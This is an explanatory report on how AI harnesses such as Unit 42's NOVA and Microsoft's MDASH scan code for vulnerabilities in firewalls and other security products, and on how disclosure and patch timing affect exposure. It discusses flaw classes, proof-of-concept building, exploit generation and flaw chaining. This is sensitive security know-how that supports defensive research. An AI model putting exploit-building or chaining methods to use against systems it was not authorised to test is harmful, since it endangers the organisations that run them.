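# AI code scanning of security products, and the timing of disclosure, patches and attacks

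## How a flaw in a security product is found, fixed and attacked

A security product is a device or program that an organisation buys to protect its other systems. Common examples are firewalls, virtual private network (VPN) gateways and endpoint agents, which are programs that watch individual laptops and servers for signs of attack. These products are themselves software, and they contain vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are mistakes in a program or its design that let someone do what the program should prevent. Since spring 2026, several makers of security products have used AI models to search their own code for flaws, and outside researchers have done the same with the software inside those products. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix, the maker has to release and announce it, and every customer has to install it. Attackers can find and exploit the flaw at any point before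 a customer installs the fix, and they can use the announcement to work out where to look.

### Why attackers go after firewalls and VPN gateways

A firewall sits where an organisation's network meets the internet and allows or blocks traffic by a set of rules. A VPN gateway lets an employee at home or in a hotel into the network through an encrypted tunnel, after checking who they are. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security considerations for edge devices (ITSM.80.101)* groups both with routers as "edge devices" and notes that they usually have public addresses that anyone on the internet can reach. These devices can hardly work without public addresses. An employee could not connect from a hotel if the VPN gateway refused all contact from strangers, so at least part of its code has to handle input from people it has not yet identified.

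These devices also hold credentials, or connect to the systems that do. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says in a directive quoted by the training institute SANS that attackers like these devices because they reach into the network and connect to identity management systems. In a case described in the Canadian guidance, the hacking group Volt Typhoon used a known flaw in an unpatched Fortinet firewall to take over a domain administrator's account that was improperly stored on the device. Such an account typically gives access to most of an organisation's Windows machines.

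An intruder on such a device is hard to detect because the firmware, the software built into the device, is usually closed. Customers receive it without source code and often without access to the underlying operating system. In July 2026 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) complained that investigators of compromised devices still often have to resort to reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its machine code. Infosecurity Magazine reported the complaint in *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed ‘Forensic Observability’ in Network Devices*. The year before, the NCSC's *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications* had asked manufacturers to let owners decrypt and inspect the data on their own devices, which suggests that owners often could not do so.

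Closed firmware is less of an obstacle to a well-funded attacker, who can buy the device and take its software apart, or steal the source code. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 espionage campaign that they link to China. Its operators sought technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. The analysts worry that the thieves could use stolen code to find new flaws in the victims' products. A vendor that scans its own source code loses its head start over outsiders if they obtain the code too.

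Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a fix was public. Of these, 43 were in products for businesses, including 21 in security and networking products. Fourteen of the 90 were in edge devices, but Charrier and colleagues think the true number is higher because most such devices can't run the monitoring agents that would catch an intruder. The telecoms company Verizon studied attacks of every kind between November 2024 and October 2025 and found that exploiting a flaw had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that this was the first time that had happened in the 19 years of Verizon's breach report. Google and Verizon both sell security services, and both can count only the break-ins that somebody noticed.

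### Two classes of bug

A memory-safety bug is a flaw in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Suppose the login page of a VPN gateway sets aside memory for a 64-character user name but never checks the input's length. A visitor who sends 500 characters overwrites whatever the program stored next to that memory. This usually crashes the gateway, but a visitor who chooses the extra characters carefully may get it to run their own instructions.

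A protocol or logic bug is a mistake in the rules a program follows, not in how it handles memory. Suppose the same gateway lets users replace a forgotten password in three steps, where they enter a name, then a code from a text message, then a new password. The program checks the code correctly, but when it accepts the new password, it doesn't check that the user completed the code step. Anyone who skips to the last page can therefore set a new password for any account. The program doesn't crash, and the attack appears in the log as an ordinary password reset.

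Memory errors made up roughly 35% of the flaws in Google's 2025 count, which covers all kinds of software. One of the main types of memory error was most common in browsers and the cores of operating systems. Charrier and colleagues often saw business appliances fail to check who a user was or what the user was allowed to do. They also saw command injection, in which a program runs text from a visitor as an instruction. Neither flaw requires a memory error. They write that logic and design flaws are harder for vendors to detect because the software is behaving as its designers intended.

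The older methods of finding bugs show why. Fuzzing, which dates from the late 1980s, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. It works very well for memory-safety bugs, and a fuzzer would probably find the 64-character user name flaw within minutes. It would probably miss the password reset flaw, because a gateway that gives an account to the wrong person keeps running normally. Fuzzers also struggle to reach code behind a login or a long exchange of messages, unless someone builds a test setup that gets them there.

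Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool follows data through the program and looks for known bad patterns, such as a copy with no length check or a visitor's text that ends up in a system command. It covers code that a fuzzer never reaches, but it tends to raise many false alarms and finds only flaws that somebody has written a rule for. A general-purpose tool has no rule for the order in which a gateway's pages must be visited, since only the gateway's designers know that order.

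That left manual review. An experienced reader can work out what a piece of code is supposed to guarantee and look for ways around it, which is how people found many of the serious logic bugs. But such readers are scarce and expensive, and a firewall's firmware can run to millions of lines, much of it old or taken from other projects, so vendors reviewed only the parts they considered risky. Language models can do some of this reading cheaply enough that vendors can consider covering a whole product.

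### The life of a flaw

A flaw goes through much the same events no matter who finds it. A developer introduces it and the vendor ships it. At some point a defender (the vendor, a researcher, or someone investigating a break-in) finds it, and an attacker may find it too. The vendor writes a fix, releases it and publishes details of the flaw, and the customer installs the fix. Most of these events can happen in a different order.

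The table follows one invented flaw in an invented firewall, with a hospital as the customer, through different orders of events.

| Event | Details held back | Details with the fix | Attacker first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor ships the flaw | 3 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 |
| Defender finds it | 4 May 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 4 May 2026 |
| Attacker finds it | 12 July 2026 | 14 June 2026 | 12 January 2026 |
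| Vendor finishes the fix | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Vendor releases the fix | 10 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Vendor publishes details | 8 July 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Hospital installs the fix | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 13 May 2026 |

The hospital is exposed during two periods. The first runs from the day the vendor ships the flaw to the day it releases a fix, and the hospital can end it only by switching the device off or blocking attacks before they reach it. This period lasts 464 days in the first two columns and 434 in the last. Most of that time is harmless because no attacker knows about the flaw, but in the last column an attacker knows for 119 days.

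Patch lag is the time between when a fix is released and when it is installed on a given system. It is 21 days in the first two columns, but the outcomes differ. When the vendor published details along with the fix, an attacker worked out the flaw four days later and had 17 days to use it on the hospital. The hospital installed the fix before the attacker arrived in the case where the vendor held the details back.

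Vendors should not always keep quiet about a flaw. Attackers can work out what a fix changed without any published details by comparing the software before and after it, a technique called patch diffing. A hospital that isn't told why an update matters may well leave it until August. The invented dates are based on neither of these things happening.

Finding more flaws, by any method, can shorten only the period before the fix. Each fix then starts a new patch lag for every customer. A vendor that finds fifty flaws in a month therefore gives its customers fifty fixes to install, though it can bundle them into one update.

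The usual names for attacked flaws follow from the two periods. Charrier and colleagues define a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available, though people also use the word loosely for any flaw the vendor doesn't know about. If the attacker in the last column used the flaw before 11 May, it was a zero-day. An n-day is a flaw that has a public fix but remains on systems whose owners have not installed it, as in the middle column from 10 June. Charrier and colleagues report that the time between publication of an n-day and its widespread use by several groups has been shrinking. CISA (2026) warned in June that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between patch and attack.

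Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately to the vendor and delay publication until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. The weak point of this practice is that it assumes nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Two parties sometimes find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. This is familiar enough that the rules for numbering flaws cover it.

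### CVE, CVSS and KEV

Those rules belong to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE, is numbered by year and serial number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set aside numbers beginning CVE-1900 for fictional examples, so the hospital's flaw could be CVE-1900-4417.

Many vendors assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, and the rules give the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, the first opportunity to do so. Flaws that can be fixed independently should get separate numbers, but an issuer that is unsure should use a single one, so one CVE may cover several flaws. Products that share the same vulnerable code also share a number. The catalogue includes only flaws that become public. The rules recommend disclosing a flaw that could do significant harm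 or that requires action from others, but they give issuers considerable discretion over which flaws qualify. A vendor that finds a minor flaw in its own code and fixes it in a routine update may leave no record in the catalogue. A count of CVEs is therefore, at best, a rough guide to how many flaws an AI scan has found.

A CVSS score rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, bases the initial score on the flaw's technical properties and assumes the worst about everything else, including whether attackers are using it. Anyone with better information can then adjust the score, so one flaw can have different scores in different places.

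The US standards institute NIST used to give outsiders a second opinion by analysing CVEs and adding its own scores, but it has cut back. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST figures quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically analysed only certain groups of CVEs, including flaws under known attack and flaws in software that the federal government uses. MeriTalk reported that NIST also no longer routinely scores a CVE if the issuer has supplied a score. For a firewall flaw, the main rating available is therefore often the vendor's rating of its own product.

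The usual reference for whether anyone has attacked a flaw is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: the flaw has a CVE, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and owners have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy system, so a listing doesn't prove that anyone lost data. Scanning for vulnerable devices and publishing a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw) do not count. A flaw that is missing from the catalogue may still be under attack without anyone having detected it.

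A June 2026 directive requires US federal agencies to consider whether a flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the device faces the public internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. If all four indicate high risk, agencies have three days to apply the fix and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. The directive aims to shorten what the table calls patch lag, but leaves vendors to deal with the period before the fix.

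The flaws that became known in 2026 raise three questions. Did AI scanning find them before attackers did? How did vendors time the release of fixes and of details about the flaws? Did the attacks come before a fix existed, or afterwards, against customers who had not yet installed it?

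## How an AI code scanner works: Unit 42's NOVA

Unit 42, the research arm of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, scanned 3,915 open-source projects over two months in 2026 with a system called NOVA (Network and Open-Source Vulnerability Analyzer). *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) explains how the system works and what it found. The projects were not Palo Alto Networks' own products, but firewalls usually contain open-source components, and vendors can scan their own code in much the same way.

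NOVA is a scanning harness, the software that gives an AI model code and tools, directs its search and tests its findings. Zou argues that a single model told only to find vulnerabilities produces too many false findings and misses whole parts of the code. NOVA therefore divides the work among agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools. A person is involved only in the final review.

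### One flaw from start to finish

Suppose NOVA scans Larder, an invented open-source program written in Go that stores backups of firewall settings. Users log in and download a backup by giving its file name. The developer forgot to make Larder check that the file is in the backup folder, so any user can also download the file that holds everyone's passwords.

An agent first chooses the project and plans the search. According to The DropTimes' *Unit 42 Says AI System Found 14,090 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, which describes Unit 42's diagram of the process, this agent summarizes the project's past vulnerabilities and lists the files to audit. Larder's developer fixed a similar mistake in the upload page two years ago, so the agent puts all the code that handles uploads and downloads on the list.

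Other agents then work out how the program is structured and where outside input enters it, which in Larder is through the login, upload and download pages. The agents also look for dangerous operations, such as opening a file, running a system command or querying a database, and trace which inputs can reach them. This narrows the search to specific questions, such as whether the file name from the download page can reach the line that opens a file. NOVA records the path from the upload page as ruled out because it passes through a check that rejects bad names, but the path from the download page has no such check.

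Static analysis tools trace such paths too, but a model can also read a developer's custom check and judge whether it is good enough.

Several discovery agents read the code in parallel and produce a ranked list of possible vulnerabilities, each with a location, a reason and an idea for an attack. An agent then has to build a proof of concept for Larder's download page, which is second on the list. The first attempt fails because Larder adds an ending to every file name, so the agent reads the error and tries again.

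The scanner needs the proof of concept because models often report code that only looks dangerous. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) includes a small program with a function that appears to send a visitor's text to a database but only writes it to a log and returns nothing. All 25 AI scans of the program reported a database flaw, but an attempt to exploit it would have failed at once.

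NOVA next replays the proof of concept on a fresh copy of the program in a clean environment and uses a fixed test to check whether it worked. For Larder, the test could look for a marker in the download that the harness had placed in the password file. Using a fresh copy ensures that the agent didn't create the problem by changing a setting in an earlier attempt. Because NOVA runs untrusted code and working exploits, it keeps them inside several layers of isolation and restricts their network access.

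A replay can still mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a similar pipeline that one person ran for 31 days on encryption libraries, compilers and other targets. One of its proofs of concept was supposed to detect a leak from the wolfSSL encryption library, but it detected the result of its own calculation instead, so it confirmed a leak it had never measured.

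Findings that pass the replay go through adversarial review, in which agents look for reasons to reject them. An agent could object that Larder's download page requires an account. The finding would then get a lower severity score but still stand, because any ordinary user could read the passwords. A final group of agents then decides whether to publish the finding, archive it or send the project back for another round.

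In the pipeline that Agarwal describes, adversarial review rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. It also sometimes accepts false flaws and rejects real ones. More than 80 agents, including ten dedicated reviewers, endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, and the error was caught only when one agent compiled the library and ran three test cases. In an image-colour library called lcms2, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. A later agent, instructed to look for a smaller file, got it down to 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw now has a CVE, but only because a person overruled the agents.

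In the last two stages, NOVA writes a candidate patch and a report for the project's maintainers. The patch for Larder makes it refuse any file outside the backup folder, and a separate agent checks that the patch works. This check is worthwhile because, in Agarwal's campaign, a model from a second developer found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that models from the first family had approved. NOVA also drafts a virtual patch, which is a rule that a firewall can use to block attacks on the flaw.

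### How much the harness adds

How much the mapping stage helps depends on the model. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used DeepSec, a free harness from Vercel Labs, to scan a real program whose flaws were not yet public. They compared a bare request to look for vulnerabilities with detailed instructions plus a map of how the program's functions connect, and scored each model's confirmed findings by number and severity. With the instructions and map, the score rose by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small model that anyone can download, and by 36% and 20% for two mid-range models. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, it rose by 2%, which is within the variation between identical runs, although the share of false reports fell. Detailed instructions without the map also improved all four models over the bare request, most of all GLM-5.1, one of the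 mid-range models, so the map probably did not account for the whole gain.

A free harness therefore helps most with cheap and downloadable models, which attackers can also run. Someone with a weaker model can use a good harness to offset part of the advantage a vendor gets from early access to a better model.

### What two months of scanning produced

Zou reports 14,090 confirmed findings, nearly all of them absent from public records. The table shows how unevenly they were distributed, and its last column gives the average number of findings per project.

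| Language or ecosystem | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2 |
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| C/C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Java/JVM | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and other | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |
| Total | 3,915 | 14,090 | 4 |

Go and JavaScript packages made up 98% of the projects, and most projects had under 10,000 lines of code. Yet 43 projects in the PHP, Java and mixed rows produced 43% of the findings. Zou explains that the PHP, Java and C/C++ rows include many large web platforms, enterprise servers and system programs. An average of 161 flaws per PHP project is possible for very large programs, but outsiders can't check the figure because Unit 42 does not name the projects.

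The share of findings rated high or critical depends on which version of the CVSS severity scale Unit 42 uses. For the same flaws, it was 28.6% (4,030 findings) under version 3.1 and 39.7% (5,600 findings) under version 4.0. In the summary at the top of the post, Zou gives only the higher share, rounded to 40%. That figure is directly comparable with older statistics only if they also used version 4.0.

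The 14,090 findings may also count some flaws more than once. NOVA found 1,280 flaws in packages that other programs depend on, and 4,141 cases in which a program could reach such a flaw through its own code. Zou does not say clearly whether the total includes those 4,141 cases. If it does, the number of separate mistakes is closer to 10,000, since correcting one package can protect many programs.

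### What the findings say about firewall firmware

Only 557 findings, or 4.0%, were memory and calculation issues. Adding resource-management and denial-of-service flaws, the other types that fuzzers tend to find, raises the share to 8.0%. The rest were mostly failures to check what a user may do, file-access flaws like Larder's, code injection and similar mistakes. This is good evidence that models can find the logic bugs that older tools miss, but much weaker evidence of how common memory-safety bugs are in software generally.

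Almost all of the scanned projects used Go or JavaScript, which manage memory automatically, so programs in these languages rarely contain the classic memory errors. In C and C++, the programmer has to manage memory. Zou says that memory-safety and resource-management flaws dominate the findings in those two languages, but the totals limit how large their share can be. Even if all 557 memory and calculation issues were in C and C++ code, they would be 29% of the 1,925 findings there. Resource-management and denial-of-service flaws could raise the share to 58% at most, and some of those were surely in other languages. Years of fuzzing may already have removed the easier memory bugs from well-known C projects.

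Firewall firmware doesn't resemble any of the rows in the table. The code that handles network traffic is usually in C or C++, while the administration pages often use scripting languages. A scan would probably find many memory errors in the network code, and more missing permission checks and command injection in the administration pages. A firewall vendor therefore can't use the 4.0% figure to predict what a scan of its own code would find.

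It also comes from scans of source code. VPN Central's *AI-powered exploitation could erase the patch window defenders rely on* reports that the most capable AI models available showed much smaller gains on compiled code in earlier Unit 42 tests. This favours vendors, who have the source code, over outsiders, except for the open-source components inside the firmware, which anyone can scan.

### Why run several models

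Zou says defenders need an ensemble, meaning several different models that scan the same code. In a test on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. The models mostly agreed on small packages but diverged on large programs, which have more paths to follow, because each model followed different ones.

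Some of this may be chance, because a model doesn't find the same things every time. A flaw that only one model reported might have turned up in another model's second attempt. Tal and colleagues had each of five Claude configurations scan ten small programs five times, and compared the findings with those of Snyk Code, their employer's own scanner. Of the 158 findings that Snyk Code had also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs, but 80 of the 161 other findings appeared in only one. Snyk sells Snyk Code as a more predictable tool, and some of the extra findings were real flaws it had missed, but the variation between identical runs is hard to dispute. Zou reports no repeat runs, so it is unclear how many of the 185 flaws the other models could not have found.

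Galea Curmi and Wilde offer a fairer test, because they ran each of 24 configurations twice on the same program. Together the configurations found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best one found only 60.4% of these in its two runs combined, which still supports using an ensemble. Only 14.3% of the flaws were unique to one model, but this doesn't contradict Zou's figure, because unique findings are less likely when more configurations are compared. Some models found about as much as the frontier models at roughly a tenth of the cost, so an ensemble need not be very expensive.

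A clean scan by one model is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's code is free of vulnerabilities. An attacker who uses a different model, or spends more time with the same one, may find what the vendor missed.

Using several models also helps in review. Agarwal cites research finding that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that this overlap was larger for more capable models. Agreement between agents that run on the same model therefore adds little evidence that a finding is real. In Agarwal's campaign, a critic from another model family rejected about five candidates that had passed every other check. These were only about 3% of all rejections, but each candidate would otherwise have moved closer to being reported to a maintainer.

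### Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft announced a similar harness, MDASH, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes more than 100 specialised agents that run on several models. In stages similar to NOVA's, the agents prepare the code, scan it, debate each candidate flaw, merge duplicates and try to trigger the flaws. The system treats a candidate as more credible when an agent can't refute it. Microsoft's engineers can add tools that supply knowledge a general model lacks. For one Windows component, they wrote a tool that builds log files in the right format to trigger suspected flaws.

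Microsoft credited MDASH with finding 16 of the flaws fixed in that month's Patch Tuesday, its regular monthly release of fixes. Four of the 16 were critical. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks Find Many Vulnerabilities by Using AI* gives the month's total as 137. The post is inconsistent about the dates, because it also says that Microsoft had fixed two of the four critical flaws in April.

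One of those two affected the Windows service that negotiates encryption keys for VPN connections. On a Windows machine set up as a VPN server, a stranger could make the service release the same memory twice and possibly run code with the system's highest privileges. The mistake was spread across six source files, so reading any one of them would not reveal it. The best clue was that the programmers had done the same thing correctly elsewhere in the code. Microsoft argues that a harness built around a single model would miss such a flaw, but it gives no test result to support this.

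MDASH's findings look very different from NOVA's. Judging by Microsoft's one-line descriptions, 13 of the 16 were memory errors or mistakes in counting references to memory. Microsoft had used MDASH to scan networking and login code in Windows, much of it in the core of the operating system. That code is closer to the traffic-handling part of a firewall than are the Go and JavaScript packages that made up most of NOVA's projects.

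Microsoft also tested MDASH on known flaws. MDASH found all 21 flaws that engineers had planted in an unpublished driver, with no false reports. It also found 96% of 28 older flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another. The planted flaws are a clean but small test. The older flaws are a weaker test because Microsoft designed the agents using past vulnerabilities and their fixes, which may have included some of these flaws. Microsoft warns that these results do not predict how many future flaws MDASH will find. MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of known flaws, but it received a description of each flaw and only had to reproduce it.

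"The harness does the work, and the model is one input," Microsoft concludes. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results on finding flaws support this more clearly for weaker models than for GPT-5.5. The harness may still matter for checking flaws, since even a very good model needs something to run its proof of concept. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to emphasise the harness, because it presented MDASH at its June developer conference as part of its security offering (Microsoft, 2026), and the harness is the part that customers can't get from another company.

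### What "confirmed" means

NOVA itself replayed and reviewed the findings that Zou calls confirmed, and people at Unit 42 then did a final check. This is much stronger evidence than a model's claim alone. The evidence is weakest for the 4,141 cases in which a program could reach a flaw in another package, because NOVA had a working proof of concept from the program itself for only 2,776 of them.

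A maintainer may also deny that a working proof of concept shows a vulnerability. Even if the download happens as the report said, Larder's developer could reply that only administrators ever get accounts, and that they can read the password file anyway.

*SoK*, a NIST-led review of AI vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter definition. It counts a finding as correct when the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms it is a real vulnerability. It also grades the evidence for each system. The lowest grade is for results that only the builder reports, the middle one for results with details others can check, such as named targets, and the highest for results with independent confirmation. Based on what Zou has published, NOVA's total would get the lowest grade. MDASH's 16 flaws would get at least the middle one, because each has a public CVE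 and Microsoft, which owns the code, fixed them all.

In independent checks of other systems, the share of reported flaws that were real varied. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial scanner. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Companies that run reward programmes for bug reports judged 72% of 886 closed reports from the XBOW scanner to be genuine. If NOVA were as accurate as Mythos Preview, about 1,300 of its findings would be wrong, and at XBOW's rate nearly 4,000 would be.

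Zou does not say how many findings maintainers have accepted or fixed. Unit 42 says it is working with maintainers and two clearinghouses, Lightwell and Akrites, to report the flaws and get them fixed. Evidence from other programmes suggests that fixes will be slow. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of reports that arrived in bulk, against 58% to 94% from programmes that sent fewer, selected reports. Google's Big Sleep, one of the selective programmes, had 82 of 87 fixed. The programmes differ in their targets and in the quality of their reports, so sending reports in bulk may not explain the whole gap. If maintainers fixed NOVA's findings at the bulk rates, they would fix about 700 to 3,700 of the 14,090 flaws.

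Palo Alto Networks benefits from a large number of findings. Fierce Network's *Palo Alto* reported that the company released the NOVA results together with a new version of its firewall software, whose main selling point is blocking attacks on flaws that have no patch yet. That protection looks more useful when there are more unfixed flaws. This is a reason to be careful with choices that make the total look more alarming, such as leading with the higher severity share, but not a reason to think that Unit 42 invented findings. Unit 42 could answer most of these doubts by publishing the maintainers' verdicts as the fixes come out.

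## Palo Alto Networks and other vendors scan their own code

Palo Alto Networks began testing Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, on 7 April 2026. The company was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected organisations early access to the model. *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026) describes the company's first scan, which covered more than 130 products and was finished by 13 May. Lee Klarich, the company's chief product and technology officer, says it was also testing Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

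On 13 May the company announced 26 CVEs covering 75 issues in its monthly batch of security advisories, which tell customers about flaws and which versions fix them. The batch usually contains fewer than five CVEs. Klarich wrote that nobody was exploiting any of the flaws and that fixes were now available for every product customers run themselves. The company had also fixed all "important" flaws in its cloud services, where customers have nothing to install. Klarich didn't say how many there were, so the scan may have found more than 75 flaws.

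This was the first batch in which AI models produced most of the findings. People or older tools found the rest of the 75, but news reports often credited AI with all of them.

### False alarms, exploits and chains

Klarich said in an interview for Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* that roughly 30% of the flaws the models reported were not real. If the models had found all 75 issues at that rate, engineers would have checked about 107 reports and thrown out 32, which is manageable for a large vendor. The rate is close to that for XBOW, where 28% of closed reports were not genuine.

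The 30% rate is an average, and it varied widely with how staff set up the models and what background they supplied. Klarich said the company had spent "a tremendous amount of time" building its scanning harness, so another vendor using the same models shouldn't expect the same rate in its first month.

In internal tests, the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time. Axios does not report how many flaws the company tried or how well defended the test systems were. This ability helps a vendor confirm flaws, but it would also save time for an attacker who has found a flaw by studying its patch and still needs an exploit.

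Klarich was most struck by the models' ability to chain flaws, or combine several into one attack. Suppose one flaw lets any visitor read a firewall's log files, and another lets an administrator run system commands that the firewall should forbid. If the logs contain administrators' session codes, a stranger can copy one, pose as that administrator and use the second flaw to take over the firewall. Each flaw looks minor on its own, because logs rarely contain secrets and administrators already control most of the device.

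The company told Axios that in several cases, flaws that might not have merited disclosure on their own became high-severity in combination. This makes a batch's severity hard to judge from outside, because a reader who sees two medium scores can't tell whether an attacker could combine the flaws.

### Why the counts disagree

An issue is a single mistake in the code, and Palo Alto Networks sometimes groups several in one CVE. For example, *CVE-2026-0262 PAN-OS* covers several flaws that let a stranger crash a firewall running PAN-OS, the company's firewall software. An advisory can cover far more. One bulletin in July covered more than 500 flaws in Chromium, the open-source browser on which the company builds its Prisma Browser.

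The security blog flyingpenguin (2026) compared Klarich's total with the company's advisory feed. The feed had only 23 CVEs for 13 May, plus a Chromium bulletin. Five more numbers from the same range led to missing pages, and the blog found no explanation for them.

*Frontier AIモデル活用による脆弱性対応プロセス* (2026), a Palo Alto Networks notice to partners in Japan, supports the lower count. The company announced 26 CVEs in the notice in advance, then listed 24 advisories there after publication, including the Chromium bulletin. Klarich may have used the planned figure.

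Klarich also wrote that the total left out CyberArk, an identity-security company that Palo Alto Networks had bought, because CyberArk discloses flaws through its own process. But three of the 23 CVEs are in Trust Protection Foundation, a product line that came with CyberArk. Palo Alto Networks labelled all three "CyberArk" in the partner notice, so flyingpenguin is right that they don't fit the stated exclusion. Without them, the batch has 20 CVEs.

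The figure of 75 issues is harder to check. Seven of the 23 published titles refer to "vulnerabilities" in the plural. If every other CVE, including the three of Klarich's 26 that are missing, covered one issue, those seven would have to cover 56, an average of eight each. That is possible, but some CVEs with singular titles may also cover more than one issue.

The size of the increase depends even more on what counts as a usual month. Klarich's post puts it at fewer than five CVEs, Cybersecurity Dive at about five, and Axios at an average of 5 to 10 vulnerabilities. Actual batches varied too. SecurityWeek reported three flaws in the company's own products in April 2026, just before the AI batch, and seven in one monthly batch in 2025.

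| May figure | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 75 issues | 5–10 vulnerabilities a month (Axios) | 7.5 to 15 times |
| 26 CVEs | fewer than 5 CVEs a month (Klarich) | more than 5 times |
| 23 CVEs | 3 in April 2026 | 7.7 times |
| 23 CVEs | 7 in one 2025 batch | 3.3 times |

The "7x" in the Axios headline is roughly 75 issues divided by 10, the top of the 5–10 range. If that range refers to CVEs, as Klarich's own baseline does, the headline compares issues with CVEs. Counting CVEs on both sides gives an increase of roughly three to eight times. Even a threefold increase is large for one month, so the disputed CVEs don't change the overall finding.

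### Were these flaws hard to find?

The blog's other main objection is that the May flaws were ordinary. It argues that commercial static analysis tools have found the same kinds of mistake in network devices for over twenty years. It also says that in nine of the 24 advisories, an attack depends on a further condition, such as an administrator's account or a position between the two ends of a connection.

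The type of flaw is weak evidence of how hard it was to find. "Authentication bypass" can describe one missing check or an interaction between several parts of a program that each look correct. Also, if older tools could easily have found these flaws, a security company would probably have used them to do so. A fair test would be to run such a tool on the versions from before May and count how many of the 75 issues it reports. Outsiders can't do this without the source code.

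The published titles give some support to Klarich's statement that the models were good at following an application's logic. Only two of the 23 name a memory error, both buffer overflows. Nine more mention only the effect, such as a crash or an information leak. The other 12 concern failures to check an identity, certificate, permission or input. Even if all nine unclear cases were memory errors, such errors would make up less than half of the batch, whereas they dominated MDASH's findings in Windows.

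The company rated three of the flaws as high-severity, and an attacker could reach all three over the network without logging in. Two could let the attacker run code on the firewall. The third, a way around the login check, mattered mainly for customers who had exposed the management page against the company's advice. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0257 PAN-OS* now also rates as high-severity a fourth flaw from the batch, which attackers later used.

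Both accounts are slanted. Klarich predicted that attackers would have similar tools within three to five months and recommended several of the company's own products as protection. The blog aims to show that the claims made for Mythos are exaggerated, and it treats the whole batch as credited to AI, although Klarich claimed only a majority.

### The batches after May

Palo Alto Networks told its Japanese partners to expect later monthly batches about as large as May's. The next four batches were much smaller. The table counts CVEs in the company's own products and leaves out the Chromium bulletins.

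| Batch | CVEs | High-severity CVEs at publication |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 23 | 3 |
| 10 June | 9 | 1 |
| 8 July | 13 | 1 |
| 12 August | 10 | 0 |
| 9 September | 9 | at least 1 |

The June figures come from SecurityWeek's *Splunk, Palo Alto Networks Patch Severe Vulnerabilities* (2026), and the July severities from its *Palo Alto Networks Patches 13 Vulnerabilities*. Palo Alto Networks lists the July and August flaws with their scores. CERT-FR, the French government's incident response team, lists nine CVEs for September in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Palo Alto Networks*. Palo Alto Networks scores one of them, a buffer overflow in PAN-OS, at 7.2, which is high severity.

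These totals include flaws that outsiders reported, but the number the company found itself almost certainly fell too. If AI models found most of the CVEs published in May, they found at least 12. The June, August and September batches each contained only 9 or 10 CVEs in total. July had 13, but SecurityWeek reported that several came from external researchers.

The company does not appear to have hidden a steady flow of findings by putting more issues into each CVE. Seven of the 23 CVE titles in May were plural, compared with four of 13 in July and one of ten in August.

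Severity also fell, from three high-severity flaws in May to about one a month afterwards. These severity labels are a better guide than the numerical scores, because the available scores are of two kinds. Those that flyingpenguin took from the May feed are base scores, whereas the company's website shows scores adjusted for whether anyone has exploited the flaw. CVE-2026-0262, for example, has a base score of 8.7 and an adjusted score of 6.6. Comparing May's top base score of 9.2 with July's top adjusted score of 7.2 would therefore overstate the decline.

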